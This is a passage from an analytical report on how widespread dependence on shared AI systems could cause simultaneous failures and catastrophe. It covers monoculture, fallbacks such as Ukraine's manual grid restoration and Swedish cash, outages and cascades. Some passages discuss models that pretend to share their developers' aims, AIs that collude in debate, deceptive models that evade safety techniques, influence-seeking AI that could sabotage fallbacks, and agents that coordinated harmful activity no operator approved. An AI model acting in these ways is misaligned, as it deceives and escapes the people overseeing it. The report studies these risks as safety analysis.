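A shared algorithm can do harm even if it never breaks down. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple model of hiring. Two firms each hire one person, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking.

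Suppose one of three applicants is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. For the algorithm, the figures are 65%, 20% and 15%.

If both firms use recruiters, the first firm hires the outstanding applicant 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm chooses between that applicant and an ordinary one, and its recruiter chooses correctly 70% of the time. One of the firms hires the outstanding applicant in 60% + (40% × 70%) = 88% of cases. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on a single list, so they miss the outstanding applicant whenever the algorithm ranks that person last. One of them hires the outstanding applicant in only 85% of cases.

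Yet each firm has a reason to use the algorithm whatever the other one does:

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 44% | 42.25% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 42.5% |

The table shows the firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant. When both firms switch to the algorithm, each firm's chance falls from 44% to 42.5%. Neither can do better by switching back alone.

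The loss is small, and it would disappear if the algorithm were much better. If it ranked the outstanding applicant last only 5% of the time, somebody would hire that person in 95% of cases. Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples include a loss of about 4% with two firms and a barely measurable one with three. Under some assumptions, sharing an algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that it does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

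The average can hide serious harm to a few people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about one applicant in 300 would have had no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about one in five had none. Some of those people were probably unsuited to the job, but applying elsewhere would not have helped a good applicant whom the models undervalued.

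The incentive matters more to the threat model than the size of the loss. A firm that keeps its own recruiter bears the cost of being different, but some of the benefit goes to others. The same is true of a bank or hospital that pays for an unusual AI system so that its system won't fail on the same day as everyone else's.

### Models that trade alike

In financial markets, similar decisions also move prices, which then affect everyone's next decision. Suppose ten funds own the same share, and each fund's sale lowers the price by one percentage point. If one fund's model sells after a 5% fall and the others wait for falls of 10%, 15% and so on, a 5% fall triggers one sale and the price ends up 6% down. If all ten models sell after a 5% fall, the price ends up 15% down. Each model may be sensible on its own, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the danger.

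Lenders have made the same mistake at the same time before. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that in the last financial crisis "converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". Those methods were much simpler than today's AI, but many lenders had made the same assumptions about borrowers.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using AI to trade might take similar positions and react alike in a crisis, making the shock worse. Both described a possible risk rather than a crash that AI had caused.

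Stock exchanges can safely halt trading while people work out what is going on. Electricity markets have less room to pause because the power grid has to keep running. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes a scenario, so far only hypothetical, in which AI agents that trade electricity copy one another and make the market unstable.

### Would safety techniques fail together?

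AI companies use several techniques to make their models safe, hoping that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this depends on the techniques failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time give almost perfect protection if their failures are independent. If they always fail together, the combination still fails 10% of the time, and a single technique that fails 1% of the time would be ten times safer.

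Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they liked. In the second, another AI does much of the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail under the same five conditions, for example if a model learned early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims, or if judging an answer were as hard as producing it.

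Other techniques had fewer weaknesses or different ones. Having two AIs debate in front of a human judge might expose a model that was pretending, but the AIs could collude. Changing a model's internal representations directly avoids that risk because it does not depend on a second AI, but a model that was already deceptive might evade it. Because these two techniques have different weaknesses, Dung and Mai think they could work well together. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses would be expensive or would produce less capable models, so competing companies have little reason to use them.

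This analysis rests on the judgement of two researchers, who call it exploratory. It shows whether a condition could defeat a technique, but not how likely that is. Two techniques with the same weakness might also fail at different times. Even so, the analysis is a reason to doubt any safety estimate that assumes the techniques fail independently.

Christiano's version of the catastrophe depends heavily on whether different companies' systems would fail under the same conditions. If they failed under different conditions, people could use the ones that still worked to deal with the others. If all the companies relied on the same few techniques, the same conditions might make all their systems fail, along with AI systems meant to monitor other AI systems. Tieman and Markou point to a small real example, the Hugging Face hack of 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity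 that no operator had approved, and few refused.

The exam results are only indirect evidence about this danger, because two models that miss the same mathematics problem will not necessarily turn against their users at the same time. Researchers could test this more directly by adapting Knight and Leveson's experiment. They would train models with different safety techniques, give them all the same opportunities to misbehave, and count how often several models take the same one.

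## Fallbacks that were kept or rebuilt: Ukraine's grid and Sweden's cash

When systems from several suppliers can fail together, a second supplier may not help, and an institution has to fall back on what it can do without any of them. Ukraine's electricity companies did this in December 2015, when attackers took over their control software and crews restored power by hand. Sweden is trying to restore cash as a fallback for shopping. Swedes had almost stopped using it by the time their government and central bank decided that people needed a way to buy food when the networks were down. Neither case involved AI, but together they show that a fallback can work under pressure and what it takes to rebuild one after it has fallen out of use.

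### The blackout of 23 December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine lost control of parts of their networks within half an hour of one another. Attackers used the companies' own control-room software to open circuit breakers, the switches that connect power lines, at 30 substations, according to *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* by the security company Dragos. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that experts widely regarded this as the first blackout caused by a cyberattack.

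Operators could not simply reverse the attackers' actions from the control rooms, because devices that passed commands to some of the substations no longer worked and many computers had lost their data. The attackers had also been able to switch off the backup power for a server room and a phone system, because those supplies were connected to the network too.

Operators cut the infected computers off from the grid and sent crews to the substations, where they closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, and much sooner in some places. Ukraine's energy ministry estimated that customers had gone without 73 megawatt-hours of electricity, about 0.015% of the country's daily consumption.

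The software took far longer to recover. Two months later, all three companies were still running "under constrained operations", according to an alert from the US government's response team for industrial control systems, quoted in Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages* (2016). In March 2016, Kim Zetter reported in WIRED that 16 substations still did not respond to remote commands, so workers had to operate their breakers by hand. After using their fallback to end the blackout that evening, the companies needed it for at least two more months to keep supplying power.

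In December 2016 another attack blacked out part of Kyiv, and engineers again restored power by hand, this time in little more than an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, later argued that the attackers had expected a manual restoration. He thought they had tried to disable the relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents, so that reconnecting the lines by hand might damage the equipment. That part of the attack failed. A human attacker could deliberately target the fallback, as could the influence-seeking AI systems that Christiano describes, whereas a software bug could disable it only by accident.

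### Would a more automated grid have coped?

Experts told Zetter that the outcome might have been worse in the United States, because many American control systems had no manual backup. Even where a breaker can be worked by hand, someone has to travel to it. Remote control saves money partly by making those trips unnecessary, so a company that has used it for decades may have fewer crews and fewer people who remember how to run a network by phone and paper diagram.

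Suppose 30 substations have lost power and each visit takes an hour and a half, including the drive. Fifteen crews would finish in three hours. If the company had cut its crews to three, they would need 15 hours. That delay could make the work harder, because substations run their protective equipment on batteries, which engineers often size to last about eight hours.

Practice with storms does give American utilities a great advantage. After a hurricane, they borrow thousands of line workers from companies elsewhere, and these workers are used to restoring power in bad conditions. But companies can lend crews only if their own networks are working, so a fault in software they all use could leave them all with nobody to borrow.

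Ukraine's experience led two US senators, Angus King and Jim Risch, to reconsider older technology. Their Securing Energy Infrastructure Act became law in December 2019 as part of a defence bill. It set up a two-year pilot programme for national laboratories and volunteer energy companies to look for weaknesses in control systems and test ways to isolate the most critical systems, for example with analogue devices, single-purpose equipment and physical controls. A working group was to turn the results into a national engineering strategy, which the Department of Energy published in 2022.

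The act's main purpose was to keep attackers out rather than to make sure that people could manage without the software, though a switch that only a person can move does both. The act did not require any company to install such a switch, and it did not mean giving up automation. Remote control lets a company restore power faster after ordinary faults, which are far more common than cyberattacks, so it makes more sense to keep hand controls as a backup than to remove the automation.

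Ukraine's success is an encouraging precedent, but the task was easy in two respects. First, the 2015 attack hit only local distribution. Power stations and the high-voltage grid kept working, so crews had a live supply to reconnect. Second, crews only had to close each breaker once. Much of the work institutions give to AI has to be repeated every minute, sometimes in quantities people could never handle, such as checking ten million card payments a day for fraud.

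### How Sweden nearly lost its cash

In 2010, 40% of people surveyed in Sweden had paid cash for their latest purchase in a shop. The share fell to 10% in 2023 and 5% in September 2025, according to *Payments Report 2026* (2026) from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. Nearly everyone else had used a physical card or one stored on a phone. People in the euro area have the same technology but still pay most often with cash in shops.

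Cash use in Sweden declined without anyone deciding to abolish it. As shoppers switched to cards, shops had less reason to accept cash, and their refusals gave shoppers less reason to carry it. About a third of people who have wanted to pay cash in a shop have been refused.

Banks cut back their cash services at the same time. *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026), the Swedish government's (Regeringen's) bill for the new cash law, reports that the number of bank counters accepting deposits fell by about 85% between 2017 and 2024, and the number of places to withdraw cash fell by about 20% between 2020 and 2025. None of the six largest banks still handles cash at its own branches. This made things harder for the shops that still took cash. Shops that had stopped gave the risk of robbery as their main reason, followed by the time it takes to handle cash and the difficulty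 of depositing it.

In 2018 the Riksbank's governor, Stefan Ingves, argued that the ability to make payments was a collective good, like defence or the courts, and that Sweden should decide before a crisis how people would pay for fuel and food. Since January 2021 the law has required the six largest banks to keep places to withdraw cash within 25 kilometres of 99.7% of the population. This protected the supply of cash but did not require shops to accept it, and the share of purchases made in cash halved between 2023 and 2025.

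Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the question more urgent. The share of Swedes who disliked the decline of cash rose from 36% in 2022 to almost half in 2023, and the Riksbank thinks the war may partly explain the rise. In January 2024 the government ordered an inquiry into how to support cash. Ingves's successor, Erik Thedéen, cited the "deteriorating security situation" when he called for faster work on payments (Finextra, *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak*).

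### What Sweden has put in place

The cheapest measure is the Riksbank's advice that households keep about 1,000 kronor (roughly €90) in cash per adult, in mixed denominations, which should cover a week's essentials. It also suggests having cards from different networks, so that if Visa fails, for example, people can still use a Mastercard. About eight in ten people say they have some cash at home.

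Since 1 July 2026, Swedish food shops and pharmacies with staffed tills have had to accept cash. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (2026), the official text of the law, limits the requirement to 25 coins and a tenth of an official index amount, or about 5,900 kronor. A shop is exempt if taking cash would make it unsafe or so expensive to run that it could not stay open. It can also refuse cash for a particular sale if it has an acceptable reason.

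The duty to accept cash is weak. According to the Swedish government's bill, no authority supervises the shops, and the law gives individual customers no right to pay in cash. On the day the law took effect, SRF's *Läden in Schweden müssen wieder Bargeld annehmen* reported that some shops had already announced they would ignore it. But a 2024 trade survey found that 97% of grocery shops already took cash, so the law's main use is probably to keep those shops from stopping.

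The law does not cover petrol stations, although the Riksbank wanted it to include staffed ones because drivers of essential transport need fuel in a crisis. The Swedish Armed Forces wanted a general duty to accept cash. The financial regulator opposed any such duty and argued that people who depend on cash would gain more from easier digital tools. The police pointed out that criminals like cash because it is hard to trace. When parliament passed the law, it asked the government to consider extending it to some public services, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*.

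The third measure lets cards work without a network. Normally a shop's terminal contacts the customer's bank, which checks the account before approving a payment. According to the Riksbank's *Offline payments*, when the connection is down, the customer inserts a physical card and enters a PIN, and the card's chip approves the purchase itself, up to a certain amount. The terminal stores the payment, and the bank takes the money from the account only after the connection returns and the terminal sends the payment.

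Offline card payment has been available for food, medicine and fuel since 1 July 2026, after an agreement between seven card issuers, Visa, Mastercard, payment companies and retailers. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) adds that the bank is studying whether Swish, the phone service that most Swedes use to pay one another, could work offline.

The agreement covers disruptions of up to seven days, but Swedish civil defence planners assume that the country must be able to cope for at least three months with a war in Europe that seriously affects important services. In a longer failure, households would need more cash than they are told to keep, or some way to get more. The Riksbank plans stricter and clearer rules for important payment companies from January 2027, and the banks have promised better services for shops that handle cash by the end of that year.

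### The cash machines of summer 2025

Sweden had an unplanned test of its cash supply before the new measures took effect. In 2025 Bankomat, which runs cash machines for the large banks, stopped paying a security firm to fill them and began filling them itself. Problems with the change put up to 30% of its machines out of service at times between May and September, and some counties had only one or a few in operation.

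Yet the banks still met the legal standard for withdrawals, because it measures only how far people live from the nearest place to get cash. By December 2025, 41% of those places were ICA supermarkets, which serve only customers of two banks, and only when there is enough cash in the till. The Riksbank also cites the supervising agency's calculation that banks could close 838 cash machines in the three largest cities without breaking the rule.

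A regulator could easily make the same mistake with AI. If it required every hospital to have a manual procedure for prescriptions, they might all comply with procedures that could handle only a tenth of a normal day's patients. It would be more useful to require hospitals to report how many prescriptions their staff could check in a day without AI.

### What a working fallback needs

These cases suggest four requirements: enough trained people, equipment that works without the lost system, authority to switch over, and regular use.

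| Requirement | Ukraine in 2015 | Sweden in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough trained people | Crews restored power at 30 substations within hours | Most food shops can take cash, but few firms transport and count it |
| Equipment that works without the lost system | Breakers that crews could close by hand | Notes, coins and cards that can approve purchases themselves |
| Authority to switch over | Operators disconnected the control computers | An agreement made in advance allows offline card payments |
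| Regular use | Crews were probably still used to working by hand | About 5% of shop purchases are in cash |

The number of people needed depends on how long the failure lasts. Closing 30 breakers takes an evening. Keeping one worker at each of 16 substations day and night would take nearly 80 full-time employees, because each covers only about 35 of the week's 168 hours after holidays and illness. A hospital might find six people to make rotas for a weekend but be unable to spare them for two months.

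Fallback equipment can depend on the lost system in ways that are easy to miss. A cash machine has to check the customer's account, so it may fail along with card payments, and people with no cash at home would then struggle to get any. An offline card terminal still needs electricity. A hospital that plans to go back to paper should check that staff can open the cupboard, find the forms and look up a patient's allergies with every computer off.

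Operators in Ukraine had to decide to cut off the tools they normally relied on, because the system was still running under the attackers' control. In most outages the system has already stopped, so nobody has to make that decision. People who discover that an AI has been making unnoticed errors would face a similar choice. A pharmacist on a night shift may need to turn off a prescription checker at once, and will hesitate if that requires a manager's approval or if the last person to do it got into trouble.

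Regular use keeps people in practice and reveals faults. In its bill, the government accepts this for payments, saying that any method meant for a crisis must also work in normal times. The Riksbank asks people to pay in cash now and then so that shops and transport firms keep handling it and people can still recognise genuine banknotes. But a fallback in daily use can still have far too little capacity. If every card payment in Sweden moved to cash, shops would handle about 20 times as many cash purchases as usual. If people bought only essentials, and these made up a quarter of all purchases, shops would still handle about five times as many as usual.

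Ukraine met these requirements largely by accident. Its companies had added remote control to older equipment that they had not yet removed. An accidental fallback costs nothing to create, but nobody is responsible for it, and routine modernisation can remove it. The American government lost its ground-based backup for GPS in much the same way. Sweden's fallback is deliberate, so people are debating its cost and gaps while there is still time to address them.

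### Why firms keep too little fallback

Suppose 20 food wholesalers in a region all use the same AI service to plan deliveries. Each could pay €100,000 a year to keep a small team that can plan deliveries by hand. The service fails for two weeks about once in 50 years, and a wholesaler without a team would then lose €2 million. That loss averages €40,000 a year, so the team costs more than twice what it saves, and a sensible wholesaler will do without it.

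But shops and households also suffer when a wholesaler stops delivering. If their losses are €8 million for each wholesaler, the team prevents total losses of €10 million every 50 years, or €200,000 a year. For the region as a whole, the team is worth twice what it costs, but the wholesaler that pays for it loses €60,000 a year. The same market failure discourages phone companies from buying better clocks, and competition makes it worse.

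The problem is greatest when all firms fail at once. A wholesaler that fails alone may permanently lose customers to rivals, so it has a strong reason to avoid failing, and the shops can buy elsewhere. If all 20 fail together, none of them loses customers to a rival, but the shops run out of food. So firms have the least reason to prepare for the failures that do the most harm to others. They may also expect the government to rescue them if they are all in trouble at once.

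This argument is a good reason to expect too little fallback, and it supports legal duties on companies that use AI, but it does not show how much fallback is worth paying for. The wholesalers' figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. In its bill, the Swedish government concludes that failing to strengthen cash services would cost society more than the new duties will cost the banks, but it admits that the banks' costs are hard to estimate. Several Swedish agencies and business groups criticised its cost analysis.

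Firms also do more on their own than one would expect from the argument. Nearly all Swedish grocery shops took cash before the law required it, mainly because customers wanted to pay that way. The offline card agreement included companies that the Riksbank's contingency rules do not cover. That agreement was difficult partly because it required coordination, since a bank gains nothing by issuing cards that work offline if shops' terminals will not accept them. The Riksbank helped by bringing the parties together.

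A fallback that is useful on ordinary days can therefore survive without much public money, as cash did while enough customers wanted to use it. A hospital might likewise keep having its pharmacists check some prescriptions without AI because this catches errors and trains new staff. If the checks were only a precaution against AI failure, they would be an obvious place to save money the next time the hospital had to cut its budget.

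## How an AI failure could become a catastrophe

None of the failures described so far came close to a catastrophe. The table compares the main ones but leaves out the experiments on doctors and programmers, because researchers took the AI away on purpose in those.

| What failed | Who lost it | How long it lasted | Fallback | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed readings on Flight 447, 2009 | One aircraft | About a minute | Pilots flying by hand | The readings returned, but the aircraft crashed |
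| AccComp's accounting program, 2015 | One firm | About two years until skills clearly improved | Accountants who had forgotten the work or never learned it | Retraining and consultants |
| Ukraine's grid control software, 2015 | Three companies with 225,000 customers cut off | Six hours without power, months without full remote control | Crews at the substations | Crews closed the breakers by hand |
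| GPS time, 2016 | Many thousands of clocks | About 14 hours | Atomic clocks and network feeds at some sites | Operators sent the satellites correct data |
| Computers running CrowdStrike's Falcon, 2024 | 8.5 million machines | Ten days until 99% were back | Paper and manual work | Technicians, often one machine at a time |
| Remote help for Waymo's taxis, 2025 | Hundreds of cars | Hours | Police directing traffic | Waymo parked the cars |
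| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 2026 | Users of all three | About four hours | Other AI services, or no AI | The companies' repairs |
| US air traffic network, 2026 | 17 of 22 high-altitude centres | Nearly five hours | Keeping aircraft on the ground | The contractor blocked the excess traffic |

The most widespread failures ended within days, and the one that lasted for years affected only one firm. To cause a catastrophe, a failure would have to be both widespread and long, and disrupt work that people cannot put off.

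### Where AI acts and where it only advises

The threat model starts with dependence, and most essential services still depend only weakly on AI. People can carry on without an AI that only advises them, though more slowly or less well. If the AI operates something itself, its failure stops the work unless a person or other software can take over.

Grid operators use AI mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and leave the second-by-second balancing to older control software. Amazon has gone further in its warehouses, announcing in July 2025 that an AI system called DeepFleet would coordinate its million robots and cut their travel time by 10%. But the robots worked before DeepFleet existed, so if the AI failed, Amazon might lose only that improvement, provided it has kept its earlier software. In medicine, Utah began a trial in January 2026 in which an AI from Doctronic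 renews some prescriptions without a doctor, though patients can still ask a doctor instead.

AI is closer to operations in defence. Two sources told CBS News that the US military had used Anthropic's Claude in its strikes on Iran in early 2026. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites reports that the military used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Until shortly before the strikes, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Commanders could still plan strikes without Claude, as they did a few years earlier, but probably more slowly.

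Losing AI today would therefore reduce productivity much more than it would threaten survival. That is a good reason to doubt that such a catastrophe could happen in 2026, but little reason to doubt that one could happen in 2036, since ChatGPT is only four years old. Institutions also have a reason to let AI act on its own once it has given good advice for a while, because the person who approves its advice becomes the slowest part of the process.

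### Lost fallback and simultaneous failure

AccComp is the best evidence for the second link, loss of fallback capacity, because a whole department became unable to do its work properly. The colonoscopy studies are more reassuring, since most found no clear loss of skill in experienced doctors. People may also need less skill in an emergency than in normal times, because a hospital can postpone everything except urgent work.

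These replies are convincing for the next few years, while most staff still remember working without AI, but they weaken as those staff retire. If one worker in 25 retires each year and every newcomer trains with AI, then after about 12 years half the profession will never have worked without it. Postponing work also helps only for a while, because many conditions that are not urgent this week will be urgent next month.

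The third link, simultaneous failure, has the strongest evidence. In the CrowdStrike crash, the GPS error and probably the outages of Claude and Grok, systems failed together, each time from a common cause that customers had not planned for. But none of these failures affected everyone. CrowdStrike's file crashed less than 1% of Windows computers, and Google recorded no fault in Gemini on the morning its three rivals were down. A physical accident is unlikely to disable every AI company at once, but a flaw shared by many models or a large war could.

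### What could keep AI away for weeks

AI outages so far have lasted hours, which most buffers can cover. To outlast those buffers, an outage would need a cause that engineers cannot fix quickly, such as by replacing a configuration file.

War damage is one possible cause of an abrupt failure. At the start of March 2026, days after the United States began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, immediately warned that the physical damage would make recovery slow, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region.

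AWS divides each region into zones, separate data centres that are meant to back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes took out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so the usual recovery plans failed. The designers had prepared for a fire or a power cut, which would normally stop only one zone, but an enemy can choose to hit several.

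*Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware) reports that strikes hit Bahrain again some weeks later, that the last reported strike came in early April, and that AWS expected restoration to take several months. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September AWS said it could not recover the data held only in one of the Emirates zones, and that the Bahrain region was still effectively offline.

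The buildings were out of action for more than six months, but many customers were back online within days. EnterpriseAM, a regional news service, listed several delivery and finance apps that had recovered as services moved to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. It had also moved its own website and restored the missing data by hand from local copies. A large bank's app and contact centre were still down at that point. AWS said in September that most customers had resumed operations elsewhere.

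Work can move from a lost data centre to others only if they have spare capacity. If the world's AI data centres run at 80% of capacity, the rest can absorb the loss of a fifth of them. If half were destroyed, the remainder could handle about five-eighths of normal demand. That might be plenty for hospitals and power companies if they had priority, but somebody would have to set the priorities and cut off other users. If submarine cables were damaged, users might also be unable to reach data centres that were still running. Kahn notes that 17 cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data between Europe, Asia and Africa.

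Zachary Kallenborn, who studies such infrastructure at King's College London, told Kahn that hardly anyone was thinking systematically about these risks. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects more attacks as AI becomes more important. He points out that an attacker can take a data centre offline by destroying some of its cooling equipment, without hitting the servers.

A legal ban or a dispute with a supplier can last even longer than a repair. In early March 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. By then Claude was widely embedded in military and national security systems, according to Fortune's *Pentagon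 officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon was slow to replace Claude, even though it had money, rival suppliers and a direct order to do so. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that the people with the most customised ways of working would have the most trouble. It also quoted an expert who worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the fast-tracked move was nearly complete. Two weeks later, a federal appeals court upheld the ban (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

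The military kept its AI during those months, so this was a planned replacement, not a sudden loss. The case is useful mainly for estimating how long a replacement takes. A supplier going bankrupt or a government imposing sanctions on another country might give users only a few days' notice, when replacing the AI takes half a year.

A chip shortage would take much longer to disrupt AI, because installed chips would keep working. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors, it recorded around 200 faults in the processors and their memory over 54 days. Even if each fault had destroyed a processor, Meta would have lost less than a tenth of them in a year at that rate. A blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would therefore halt the growth of AI long before it shut down existing systems. The blockade would do more harm if war also destroyed machines,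 because nobody could replace them.

A company or regulator might also withdraw a model after finding it unsafe. The company could usually go back to an earlier version within hours, but if that version had the same flaw, a fix might take much longer. In aviation, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. Airlines kept flying because they had other aircraft, but if an AI flaw came from a training method that every company used, there might be no trustworthy model to switch to.

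In Christiano's scenario, the systems keep running but stop serving people. How long the failure lasts depends on whether people can regain control, not on how long repairs take. This is the most speculative of these causes and the only one with no obvious limit on its duration.

### Downloaded models as a backup

Anyone can download some AI models and run them on their own computers, so no supplier can cut them off. In *When Intelligence Becomes Infrastructure*, a personal essay with no new data, Kaminov (2026) suggests that society could keep such models in reserve. This is probably the best reply to the fear of a long outage, because a copy on a hospital's own server, for example, would survive a ban, a bankruptcy or a fire at a distant data centre.

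Computing power is the first limit. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fills about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each. It needs a server with several specialised chips, while an office computer typically has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Smaller models do run on office computers, and one of them might well write a staff rota but would be a poor substitute for an agent that manages a supply chain. During a general outage, everyone would want to rent the same few servers that can run the large models.

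The second limit is staff, because somebody has to install the model, connect it to the hospital's records, and test it on the hospital's own tasks before anyone relies on it. A hospital that had done this in advance could switch over in an afternoon, but one that started when the outage began might need weeks. A downloaded model may also make the same errors as the model it replaces, so it is a better backup for an outage than for a silent error.

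### From lost AI to lost electricity

The fifth link requires harm to spread from one sector to another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI failures could grow into disasters, warns against treating simultaneous failures as evidence of a cascade, because they may instead share a common cause.

A failure in one system can spread to another, which then makes the first failure worse. During a severe freeze in Texas in February 2021, gas production fell and power stations ran short of fuel. Grid operators cut off customers to save the rest of the grid, and some of those cuts switched off equipment that supplied gas to the power stations. The state's health department counted 246 deaths from the storm. No AI was involved, and the freeze damaged both sectors directly, but their dependence on each other worsened the shortages of both gas and electricity.

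Electricity matters most because nearly everything else needs it. *Lights Out* (2012), by Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell, compared deaths in New York City during the two-day blackout of August 2003 with the number expected at that time of year, allowing for the weather. Deaths from accidents more than doubled and deaths from disease rose by about a quarter, for a total of roughly 90 extra deaths in a city of eight million.

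The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, but most people had power again by the next morning. Officials and news reports linked at least eight deaths to it, including three members of one family who died from a generator's fumes. This count is not directly comparable with the figure for New York, because a list of known victims leaves out people who died of heart or lung disease that the blackout made worse. Such deaths made up most of the extra deaths in New York.

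If New York's death rate had continued for two weeks, about 630 people would have died, or one in 13,000. The rate would probably have risen as clean water and medicine ran out. Puerto Rico lost power for much longer after Hurricane Maria in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths in about the first six months. That total, which includes deaths caused by the storm itself, was less than one in 1,000 of the population. Puerto Rico also had help from the mainland, and a country could not count on such help if its neighbours had lost power too.

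For this to kill a large share of a population, food supplies would have to fail. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit group, studies how people could eat if industry stopped. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), by Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues, some of them from ALLFED, uses a statistical model to estimate how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would change if the whole world lost electricity and with it the production of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. In the model, yields fell by between 15% and 37% in the first year, depending on the crop, as farmers rationed their remaining stocks of these supplies. Once the stocks ran out, yields fell by between 35% and 48%.

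These falls would not lead directly to starvation, because more than a third of the calories in the world's crops now go to animals, and people could eat much of that themselves. An earlier study, *Feeding Everyone if Industry Is Disabled* (2016), concluded that people could in principle grow enough by feeding less to animals, wasting less and planting more land. David Denkenberger, who co-wrote it, later co-founded ALLFED. The food would also have to reach people, and the yield model does not cover how it would get to cities without fuel or whether countries with a surplus would share it.

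The larger problem is that the threat model assumes electricity fails worldwide and stays off for a year or more. Solar storms and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could cause such a blackout by wrecking equipment such as large transformers, which take many months to replace. An AI outage would leave the transformers intact. Operators could run a damaged or badly planned grid at reduced capacity, as Ukraine's did, unless nobody remembered how or the AI had deliberately destroyed equipment before it failed. Both crop studies therefore describe how bad a long worldwide blackout could be, but give no reason to think that losing AI would cause one.

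### When the people who repair AI need AI

The sixth link is failed recovery. Its most likely cause is circular dependence, where people need a system to repair it. This happened briefly at Facebook on 4 October 2021, when a mistake during maintenance cut its data centres off from the internet. The fault also disabled the tools that engineers used to repair such faults, so they had to go to the data centres in person, where strict security slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours.

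Data centres could develop the same problem with AI. Operators use AI to detect faults and predict which equipment will break, according to *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (Weinschenk, 2026), a report from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres. Newer tools diagnose faults, rank them by urgency and sometimes make repairs through the control system. If operators stop diagnosing faults themselves, they may be unable to restart the machines that run AI when AI is unavailable.

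Weinschenk also describes managers who saw staff focus so closely on scanning QR codes that they walked past visible fuel and coolant leaks. New recruits may never learn how the whole site works, because AI lets companies train them quickly for narrow tasks while a few experts handle the hard cases. If many sites failed together, they would all need those experts at once.

The warning is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. Weinschenk admits that research on skill loss in data centres is limited, and relies on findings from other fields. One of the main ones comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, which later studies have not confirmed. The report also describes two incidents from March 2026 in which engineers at Meta and Amazon followed bad advice from an AI. Both were cases of too much trust in AI rather than an inability to work without it. The institute also sells training,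 so it has an interest in concluding that operators need more of it.

AI could also make recovery faster. After a storm or a cyberattack, an AI that can read thousands of logs in a minute would find the fault sooner than engineers would, and it could guide less experienced staff through the repair. Since most disasters leave AI running somewhere, this benefit would apply far more often than the harm from circular dependence. Even after an AI failure, AI on the first restored servers could help engineers restore the others. But if a failure disables all the AI the engineers can use, or leaves them unable to trust it, they would have to make the repairs alone, with less practice because AI had helped with every smaller repair for years.

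### Disruption and permanent collapse

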